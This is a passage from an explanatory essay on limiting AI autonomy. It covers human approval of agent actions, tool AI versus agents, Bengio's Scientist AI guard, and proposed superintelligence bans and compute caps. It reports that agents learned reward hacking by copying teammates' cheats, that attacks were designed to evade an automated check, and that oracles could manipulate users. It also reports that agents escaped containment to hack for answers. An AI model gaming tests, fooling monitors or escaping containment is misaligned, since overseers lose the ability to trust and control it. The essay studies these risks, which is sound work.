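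If the programmer has to approve all 200 actions in a day, spending 30 seconds on each would take 100 minutes, and few people would keep that up. At 5 seconds each, the approvals would take about 17 minutes. Suppose the programmer then does as well as Anthropic's testers, catching 17 per cent of harmful actions among the first 50 prompts of the day and 5 per cent among the other 150. The average is (50 × 17 + 150 × 5) / 200, or 8 per cent, so the programmer would stop between one and two of the 20 harmful actions.

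In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were classed as irreversible. If the programmer has to approve only those, they get 160 prompts in 100 days, and spending five minutes on each would take an average of 8 minutes a day. Nobody has measured what share of harmful actions people catch under these conditions, so the table gives two possibilities, the testers' early rate of 17 per cent and a more hopeful 60 per cent.

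| Rule | Time per day | Irreversible harmful actions missed, out of 5 | Reversible harmful actions missed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 17 minutes | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| A person approves irreversible actions and catches 17 per cent | 8 minutes | 4.2 | 15 |
| A person approves irreversible actions and catches 60 per cent | 8 minutes | 2 | 15 |
| An automated check reviews everything and catches 89 per cent | None | 0.6 | 1.7 |

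Requiring approval only for irreversible actions takes half as much time as requiring it for every action, and prevents more irreversible harm. But the gain is small unless people use the time saved to examine each action properly. At 17 per cent, the rule stops fewer harmful actions in total than requiring approval for every action does, because all the reversible ones go ahead. It is a good rule if the reversible actions are easy to undo, as they often are in programming, where tools keep earlier versions of every file.

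The rule also requires the system to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible. The agent wrongly said Lemkin's database could not be recovered, but mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one would be worse. Sending an email is obviously irreversible, but a series of small edits that each look reversible may add up to damage that nobody can trace.

The automated check does best by far on these numbers, but its 89 per cent comes from one set of planted commands, and attackers can look for commands it misses. The testing company Apollo Research designed attacks to evade the check. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. A check shared by millions of people also has the same gaps for all of them, whereas careless users overlook different things.

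### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

Approving actions one at a time also misses what agents pick up from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

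Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it, or 34 per cent, cheated as well. The record may have influenced them partly by indicating what the team allowed and partly by giving them working code that passed the faulty test. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted.

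Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent within three more rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12 per cent. Warnings worked much less well after a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the warning came with a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

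These numbers do not apply to all agents. About four-fifths of the sessions used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. The habit did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

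Even so, the results are a serious problem for certificates that depend on testing each agent separately. An examiner who tested the main model alone would have seen it cheat in 7 per cent of cases and could not have predicted 94 per cent. Baxi's rule, which limits a chain of agents to what its weakest member may do, would not help, because every member could pass its own audit. A human approver could miss the cheating too, because code written to satisfy a faulty test can look like any other code that passes.

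A limit on a team of agents therefore has to cover what they share as well as what each may do. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and making sure warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. A company could also keep rejected work out of the shared record, though nobody has yet tested whether this stops the cheating from spreading.

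## AI that answers but does not act

Building AI that takes no actions is a stricter limit than requiring human approval. Such a system, often called tool AI, answers questions, makes predictions or recommends plans, and people decide what to do with the results. This restricts the system's autonomy but not its capability. Supporters hope that a very intelligent adviser could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI with much less danger. Critics expect people to prefer systems that act, and doubt that a system built to advise would be limited to that role for long.

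### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, he explained that tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. Most software keeps calculation and action separate, so Karnofsky thought programmers could build even a general AI as a tool.

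A tool's safety depends on what it displays. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that a summary might leave out or play down a drawback that matters to people. A driver soon notices a bad route, but an official who asks for a plan to reorganise a power grid may not notice what the summary omits.

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a related design, the "oracle", in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle acts on the world only by answering questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it may have goals of its own, so people have to confine it and restrict what it can communicate. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Advice on economic policy, for example, would be much harder to check than the factors of a large number, which anyone can multiply together. Gwern also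 lists problems from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. For example, an oracle that aims to be right as often as possible could manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or give answers that make the world easier to predict.

K. Eric Drexler, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a looser limit in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined many AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stops. An engineering firm could use one service to propose designs, another to test them and another to estimate costs. Together the services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing new services, but no single system would pursue long-term goals. The services may act, for instance by running a test, but Drexler limits how much each one does and for how long.

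### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, leads the most detailed current project of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. The paper treats agency as a combination of intelligence, the pursuit of goals and the range of actions open to a system. The proposal is to increase intelligence while restricting goals and actions.

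Disconnecting an ordinary chatbot from its tools would not satisfy Bengio and colleagues, who also object to how chatbots are trained. They argue that training a chatbot to imitate human writing can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that then rewarding it for answers people like can encourage deception. Their design therefore changes the training as well. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

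*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software first sorts the training data. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of computer programs count as facts. Nearly everything else enters only as a record that somebody said it, with details such as the source and date. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why someone wrote this and separately estimate the probability that it is true.

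The system weighs explanations by Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible a theory was beforehand by how well it predicts the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The system can learn from what people write without assuming it is true. Suppose ten online reviews say that a pill cures colds. Before reading them, the system gives a 1 per cent chance that the pill works and a 20 per cent chance that it is useless and the seller paid for praise. If the reviews are equally likely under both explanations, fraud remains 20 times as likely as the pill working. A careful trial then produces a result that is 40 times as likely if the pill works as if it is useless, so the system now considers it twice as likely that the pill works as that the reviews were fraudulent.

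For a difficult question, the system can suggest intermediate statements and average over whether they are true. Asked whether a bridge will survive a flood, it might estimate an 80 per cent chance that the foundations stand on rock, a 95 per cent chance of survival if they do and a 50 per cent chance if they don't. The answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86 per cent. A person can also see from the intermediate statements where the number came from.

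A prediction can change what it predicts, as when a forecast influences an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose sometimes asking the system about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

### A predictor as a guard

A predictor that only estimates probabilities can also check other systems. Before an agent acts, a separate program gets the predictor's estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the program withholds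 the answer.

The 2026 design compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If *p*₁ is the probability of harm when the program releases the answer and *p*₀ the probability when it does not, the program withholds the answer if

log(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If the risk in the toxin example would have been 1 per cent without the answer, the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42.

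This measure allows only tiny increases in the risk of rare disasters, but much larger increases in risks that are already high. Suppose α allows the odds to double at most. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million would fail, but one that raises it from 30 to 40 per cent would pass, because the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6. Designers might also want to limit the total risk.

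Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the guard does not need a mathematical definition of harm. People describe the harm in ordinary language, and if the description has several meanings, the system should give a less certain estimate and probably refuse the request. This avoids the difficult problem of defining harm mathematically, but it could also make the guard refuse many harmless requests.

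### The argument that the predictor is safe

Even an accurate predictor could have reasons to deceive. LawZero compares it to a Brazilian footballer who has to forecast the World Cup and can ensure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. To remove this motive, developers would train the predictor only on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers, an approach called "consequence invariance".

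Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A serious harm would get past the guard only if the predictor consistently underestimated danger across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours them.

In a simplified version of this argument, a disaster requires 20 false reassurances, each with a 1 in 10 chance of occurring by accident. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 occur is 1 in 10²⁰. But errors in one neural network often share a cause. If the training data contain nothing about a new kind of toxin, the system may get all 20 questions wrong. The proof does not cover errors caused by missing data, and it measures safety against the best conclusion the data allow, not against the truth.

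The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse. It depends, too, on sorting the data correctly, and Bengio and colleagues have set requirements for the sorting but have no finished algorithm. This is a large gap, because if the sorting software labels a false claim as a fact, the predictor will treat it as true. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

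### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By the following summer it had about 40 employees but had not decided what its product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia in July, and Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026).

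By late 2026, LawZero had produced mainly theory and small experiments, and had not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. In one experiment, its researchers found that existing language models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity. LawZero plans to show its first products in 2027, beginning with a guard for other companies' models.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first versions would be rough and would probably not meet the conditions of the mathematical argument. Developers will therefore have to show through testing that the early guard works, as with any other safety filter.

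### Why tools may lose to agents

Gwern argued in 2016 that tool AI would be unstable even if it worked, because agents are worth more when they don't have to wait for people, and because the ability to act makes a system more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps limit the gain. Suppose an AI system needs ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs ten minutes to check it. Removing the person would make the process twice as fast, cutting it from 20 minutes to 10. If a better system does its part in one minute, the process takes 11 minutes with the person and one minute without, so removing the person makes it 11 times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, even though the check takes no longer.

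A person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, and players later selected among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including slips of the mouse, were deciding more and more games. Chess suits machines unusually well, though, because its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself. An official deciding whether to close a hospital has to weigh interests that no score captures.

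Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination and would rather not drive. Companies therefore have a reason to sell AI that does the whole task instead of only advising on it.

The other half of the argument is that agents can learn more efficiently than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer, so an ideal agent should perform at least as well as a tool, and better wherever an action helps. One useful action is choosing what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a new alloy's melting point to the nearest degree, within a range of 1,000 degrees. If it can choose the temperature of each test, it can halve the range every time and needs about 10 tests, but it may need more than a thousand if it has only the results of old tests at random temperatures. Gwern gives further examples, including medical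 trials that stop early when the answer is clear, and neural networks that choose which parts of an input to examine or how long to compute.

These examples use the word "action" very broadly. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph is not exercising power over anybody, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could do the same. Only some of the advantages, such as running experiments or searching for new information, require access to the world. A person can still carry out the tests that an adviser recommends, and Bengio and colleagues expect to derive good experiments from predictions alone. Relying on a person adds a delay, which is small for a trial that lasts two years but large for a program that could run a thousand tests an hour. Gwern's point about learning therefore partly repeats the point about speed.

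### How an adviser can become an agent

Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that an AI limited to answering may recommend removing that limit. Suppose a company asks it for the most effective plan to increase sales, using only resources the company controls. The AI is one of those resources and may be the best strategist available, so the highest-scoring plan could be to put it in charge of sales. This may not be obvious from the recommendation, since a complicated plan might give the AI control as a side effect, or arrange for managers to consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

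Armstrong's argument assumes only that the system searches for the most effective plan, although his title describes it as wanting something. Commenters replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do just that, as Google Maps does. Armstrong answered that the suggested plan may still be one that turns the tool into an agent. He accepted that he had shown this only for a simple imaginary case. The managers could refuse an open proposal to put the system in charge, so the danger is greatest when they do not understand the plan or have a strong reason to accept it.

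A user can also deliberately turn an adviser into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a simple program could do this with Scientist AI. The program asks the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. The predictor still only answers questions, but together with the program it forms an agent. Whoever controls the predictor can therefore remove the limit without retraining, and Bengio and colleagues say only guards, security and law can prevent this.

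Companies may well want to let their AI systems act. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that discussions of "boxed" AI focus too much on escape, because owners may release a system voluntarily. A business that puts AI in charge can decide faster and save on staff, and its competitors then have to follow or lose customers. Large firms may hesitate because a malfunction could cost them a great deal, but their hesitation gives start-ups a chance to compete. Sotala points out that financial firms kept trusting trading programs with huge sums despite the risk. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault.

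Fear of such losses can also discourage companies from letting AI act on its own. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If a company has to pay for every mistake its agent makes, keeping a person in charge may be cheaper. This incentive is weakest for disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

### Fifty recommendations a day

An AI adviser can also gain control without any change to its permissions. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* describes a corporation whose AI officially only gives advice, but the AI has never been wrong, and no employee will risk their job by going against it.

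Suppose a purchasing manager at a supermarket chain receives 50 recommendations a day from an AI system about prices, orders and suppliers. Each takes ten minutes to check properly, so checking them all would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. Signing one without reading it takes five seconds. Over 250 working days the system makes 12,500 recommendations. Assume that 1 per cent of them, or 125, would do serious harm, and that the manager recognises 80 per cent of the harmful ones she checks.

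| What the manager does | Time per day | Harmful recommendations carried out in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 |
| Checks 10 at random and signs the rest | About 1 hour 45 minutes | 105 |
| Signs all 50 unread | About 4 minutes | 125 |

If she signs everything it recommends, the system controls purchasing as fully as an agent with its own access to the ordering software. It still counts as level 4 on the 1978 scale, because she is free to ignore its advice. Her signature also makes her responsible for decisions she has not considered.

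Her incentives make this likely. She can blame the software for a loss if she followed its advice, but not if she overruled it. Users of coding agents behave similarly, approving nearly every prompt. After a year of her signing without reading, her employer may reasonably ask why it pays for her signature, and connect the system directly to the suppliers.

The company could keep relying on her judgement by limiting the system to ten recommendations a day. She could then check them all in under two hours, and about five harmful ones a year would get through. Other staff would have to make the remaining 40 decisions a day, so the company would lose most of the savings. A cheaper option is to have a guard pick out the recommendations most likely to do harm for her to check, much as software directed radiologists to the riskiest images in the Swedish screening trial. How much harm she prevented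 would then depend on how well the guard chose.

### Replies to the argument for agents

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that people will build useful agents but disputes that agency is the source of intelligence. He argues that training a model to predict a fixed body of data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. By his account, developers spent 99.9 per cent of the computing power for GPT-3.5 on such training and needed only a small addition to turn the result into a chatbot. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, so that figure no longer describes leading models. Barak's argument also poses a problem for tool AI, because if most of the intelligence is already in the predictor, turning it into an agent takes little extra computing power.

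Drexler answers that bounded services can meet the demand for results. A customer who wants a parcel delivered or a program written does not need a system with lasting goals. This is plausible for most purchases, and many current agents stop when they finish a task. But businesses also want someone to coordinate the services, and if an AI system does that for months, the combined system may behave much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

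Bengio now accepts that the world wants agents. He told 80,000 Hours that a predictor could make them safer in the short term, because blocking a harmful action requires only a forecast of its effects. He considers today's guard models unsatisfactory because a small one may be easy to fool and a large one trained like the agent may be as dishonest as the agent. A guard as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing needed, although he thinks a specialised one could be smaller.

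Bengio concedes that a more intelligent agent trained to get past a separate guard could search for questions the guard answers wrongly, and he calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless". His longer-term plan is to train the agent and the guard together as one network, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the guard's errors. This might produce a safer agent, but it would abandon the original limit of answering without acting. Wiblin, who interviewed him, also reports that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are advancing so fast.

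### The 2016 prediction ten years later

Gwern was right that people would want agents. Leading companies now sell agents that write software and operate other programs, and the most popular coding agents increasingly run without human approval. Robotaxis drive passengers instead of suggesting routes to a human driver. Bengio's move from a pure predictor towards an agent is further evidence, because he had strong reasons to resist it.

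Serious accidents have also not ended the demand for agents or made companies return to tools. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks. These incidents support Karnofsky's view that agents are more dangerous than tools.

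It is less clear that a system has to be an agent to be highly intelligent. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved how models reason about mathematics and programming, which supports Gwern's argument. But a model trained this way can still be a tool if people only let it answer questions. Although it would meet Karnofsky's definition, its training rewarded it for results, so it would not meet Bengio's. The success of reinforcement learning therefore shows that rewards are useful in training, but it does not show that a system must be allowed to act when people use it.

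Nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI large enough to compare with the leading models, and Bengio plans to begin with small ones. A fair test would be to train two models of the same size on the same material, one by Bengio's method and one in the usual way, and compare their forecasts, research ideas and honesty. If his method matched the usual one, companies could adopt it without falling behind, and he thinks governments would find it easier to require. If it did much worse, companies would probably build agents unless a rule bound all of them.

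## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Since 2025, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed rules that would apply to every AI developer. A ban on superintelligence would stop developers from building any system above a certain level of capability, whatever its intended use, whereas most limits on robots, cars and software agents restrict what a finished system may do on its own.

### Aguirre's plan

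Aguirre set out a plan of this kind in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to prevent machines from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace workers and eventually companies and governments. He also thinks nobody could control such a machine, because it would pursue its own goals more competently than the people trying to stop it.

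In his view, making such systems obedient would remove only part of the danger. A few companies could still use them to take over most economic activity, and a government that feared a rival's system might go to war over it.

Developers could still build what Aguirre calls "Tool AI". He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky did, for any system that avoids the triple combination and stays under human control. A robotaxi could therefore qualify even though it acts. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

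The plan's weak point is autonomy, because it is the easiest of the three properties to add later. A user can turn a general and very capable adviser into an agent with a short program, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged about their own predictor. Keeping the three properties apart therefore also requires limiting generality or intelligence, which Aguirre proposes to do mainly by capping computing power.

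### Computing caps in numbers

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, called operations. Aguirre's worked example limits training to 10²⁷ operations, to keep systems from becoming too powerful, and limits a running system to 10²⁰ operations per second, to keep it from working too fast. Governments would write the caps into law, and chipmakers would enforce them by building security features into AI chips, like those that protect phones. A chip might, for example, stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence.

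Below the caps, a developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even without negligence. Developers would also have to provide stronger evidence of safety before training and releasing more dangerous systems.

Other proposals set much lower limits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The table shows how long a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each limit if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

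| Proposal | Limit on training (operations) | Time for the cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's example | 10²⁷ | About 290 days |
| The Act's pause | 10²⁵ | About 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10²⁴ | About 7 hours |

A computing cap is easier to check than a limit on intelligence, because inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the number of operations is only a rough measure of danger. A weather model trained with 10²⁸ operations would exceed all three limits despite having no autonomy and little generality, while a much smaller model that was good at AI research might not exceed any of them.

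### From a one-sentence statement to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement specifies no threshold, penalty or enforcement body, which probably made it easier for people with such different politics to sign.

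Lawmakers in two countries followed with bills in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to a recent accident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

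According to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Act defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms human thinking in "most domains or tasks", or any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later wording leaves out systems that only match people.

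The Act would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it describes as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

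The pause on advanced systems would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could also face what their summary calls a "corporate death penalty".

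The Statement would let the prohibition end once its two conditions were met, whereas the Act would ban superintelligence permanently. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, opposes a permanent ban by one country, though he could accept a pause of several years and wants an AI agency. A later Congress could repeal the Act, but the Act sets no standard of evidence for doing so.

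Congress has not passed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass under Republican control, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

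### Time for safety research, and chips to count

Carlsmith argues that if humanity would survive some scenarios only by slowing AI development, then refusing ever to slow down amounts to a plan to die in those scenarios. This makes it hard to accept that losing control of AI is a realistic danger and still reject every limit in advance. The argument has no force for someone who thinks such scenarios are fantasy, and it does not establish which limit to adopt.

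He also compares AI with nuclear power and commercial flight, where companies must already present detailed evidence of safety. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to present at least as much, and that an independent body should check that evidence. He would rather have a check before each new level of capability than a single long pause followed by a race. California's permits for driverless cars work similarly, since a company has to earn each expansion. AI systems may eventually do most of the safety research themselves, but they would still need time to do it.

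Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to stop all research on the path to superintelligence. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, they argue that this is practical because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could therefore, they say, watch data centres and leave ordinary computer users alone.

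Carlsmith argues against a complete halt partly because researchers would lose the advanced systems they need to study. He also doubts that governments could maintain one for decades, since leaders change and any party can withdraw. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that studying more capable systems is too dangerous. The dispute depends on whether researchers can learn enough from systems that are still safe to build.

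### Whether the Act would ban today's AI

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the Act would outlaw systems already in use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the Act's list of forbidden traits. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

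Developments inside AI companies support this reading. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Reason also cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A company might dispute that AI is "greatly" accelerating its research, but it would struggle to deny that it had automated some of that research.

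Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. Supporters could also argue that the list is meant to cover systems before they become superintelligent, because restricting them afterwards may be too late. That aim is reasonable, but supporters would have to defend taking away products that people already use, including for medical research.

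A narrower law could set a numerical limit, such as a cap on the share of a company's research that AI may complete without close supervision. Companies would have an incentive to count tasks in whatever way kept the share low. The definition of superintelligence is similarly incomplete, because "most domains" doesn't specify which domains count or whether the system must beat an average person or the best expert. *Reason*'s objection is therefore strong against the precursor list, but it does not apply to the computing threshold, which an inspector can check without deciding what counts as automation.

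### Whether computing caps can last

Computing caps become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

If that rate continues, a government would have to divide its cap by eight every two years to keep out of reach what 10²⁷ operations can achieve today. The cap would fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations after four years and 3 × 10²² after ten. A powerful gaming graphics card can perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so ten of them could, in theory, reach the ten-year cap in a year. Inspectors who can find a data centre with 100,000 chips could not find every room with ten graphics cards.

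Aguirre's cap may already be too high to stop recursive self-improvement. If the models that now do part of Anthropic's research took fewer than 10²⁷ operations to train, the cap would permit systems that are already helping to build their successors. It would still stop the largest future training runs.

If Anyone Builds It accepts that a consumer laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to stop the research behind those improvements. Algorithms are much harder to police than chips, since a researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a small computer. But developers also test new methods in large experiments, which a cap on computing would restrict. The cap would probably slow efficiency gains, although nobody knows by how much. Unless governments also restrict research, a cap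 is more useful for gaining several years than for permanent protection.

### Who would hold the power

An institution powerful enough to stop a dangerous project anywhere in the world could abuse that power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. Their proposed treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so it would not transfer the technology from companies to the state.

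This reply is convincing while enforcement means counting large data centres. It weakens as AI needs fewer chips, because inspectors would then have to watch many more people. A government that wanted to keep the ban would have to search more intrusively or accept a growing risk that someone would evade it.

Carlsmith worries more about regimes that allow some development to continue. If only approved projects may build advanced AI, whoever grants approval decides who gets access to the most powerful technology. A complete halt avoids much of this problem because nobody gets the technology, but it rules out the safety research he wants the extra time for. Courts, published rules and several competing approved projects could reduce the concentration of power, though each extra project would give inspectors more to check.

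### Cures and growth that come later

A delay could also lead to more deaths if safe superintelligence would cure diseases. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, who weighs this harm for people alive today. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points.

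Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, and safety research would lower it to 15 per cent after one year, 12 after two, 11 after three and 10.5 after four. The first three years of delay are worthwhile by this test, because they reduce the risk by five, three and one percentage points. The fourth reduces it by only half a point, so it does more harm than good for people alive today. How fast the risk is falling therefore matters more than how high it is. Bostrom concludes that even a risk of 99 per cent would usually justify a delay of only a few years.

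Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. He puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, so the fourth year in the example would still be worthwhile. He expects at least a few years of delay to pass the test, and possibly many more.

Nobody can measure these risks to within half a percentage point, so a government cannot use the calculation to decide when to end a pause. The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death also strongly favors the case against delay, because new drugs would still need trials and hospitals would still need staff. Delaying economic growth does less harm than delaying a cure, since a country can still become rich ten years later, but a cure comes too late for patients who die in the meantime. Less capable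 AI could produce some of the cures during a pause, which is a good reason to prefer a cap that exempts medical systems over one that pauses almost all large models.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose this kind of restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. They argue that attempts to keep most people from having powerful AI would be hard to enforce, would concentrate control in a few organisations, and would leave society unprepared if the restrictions failed. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm.

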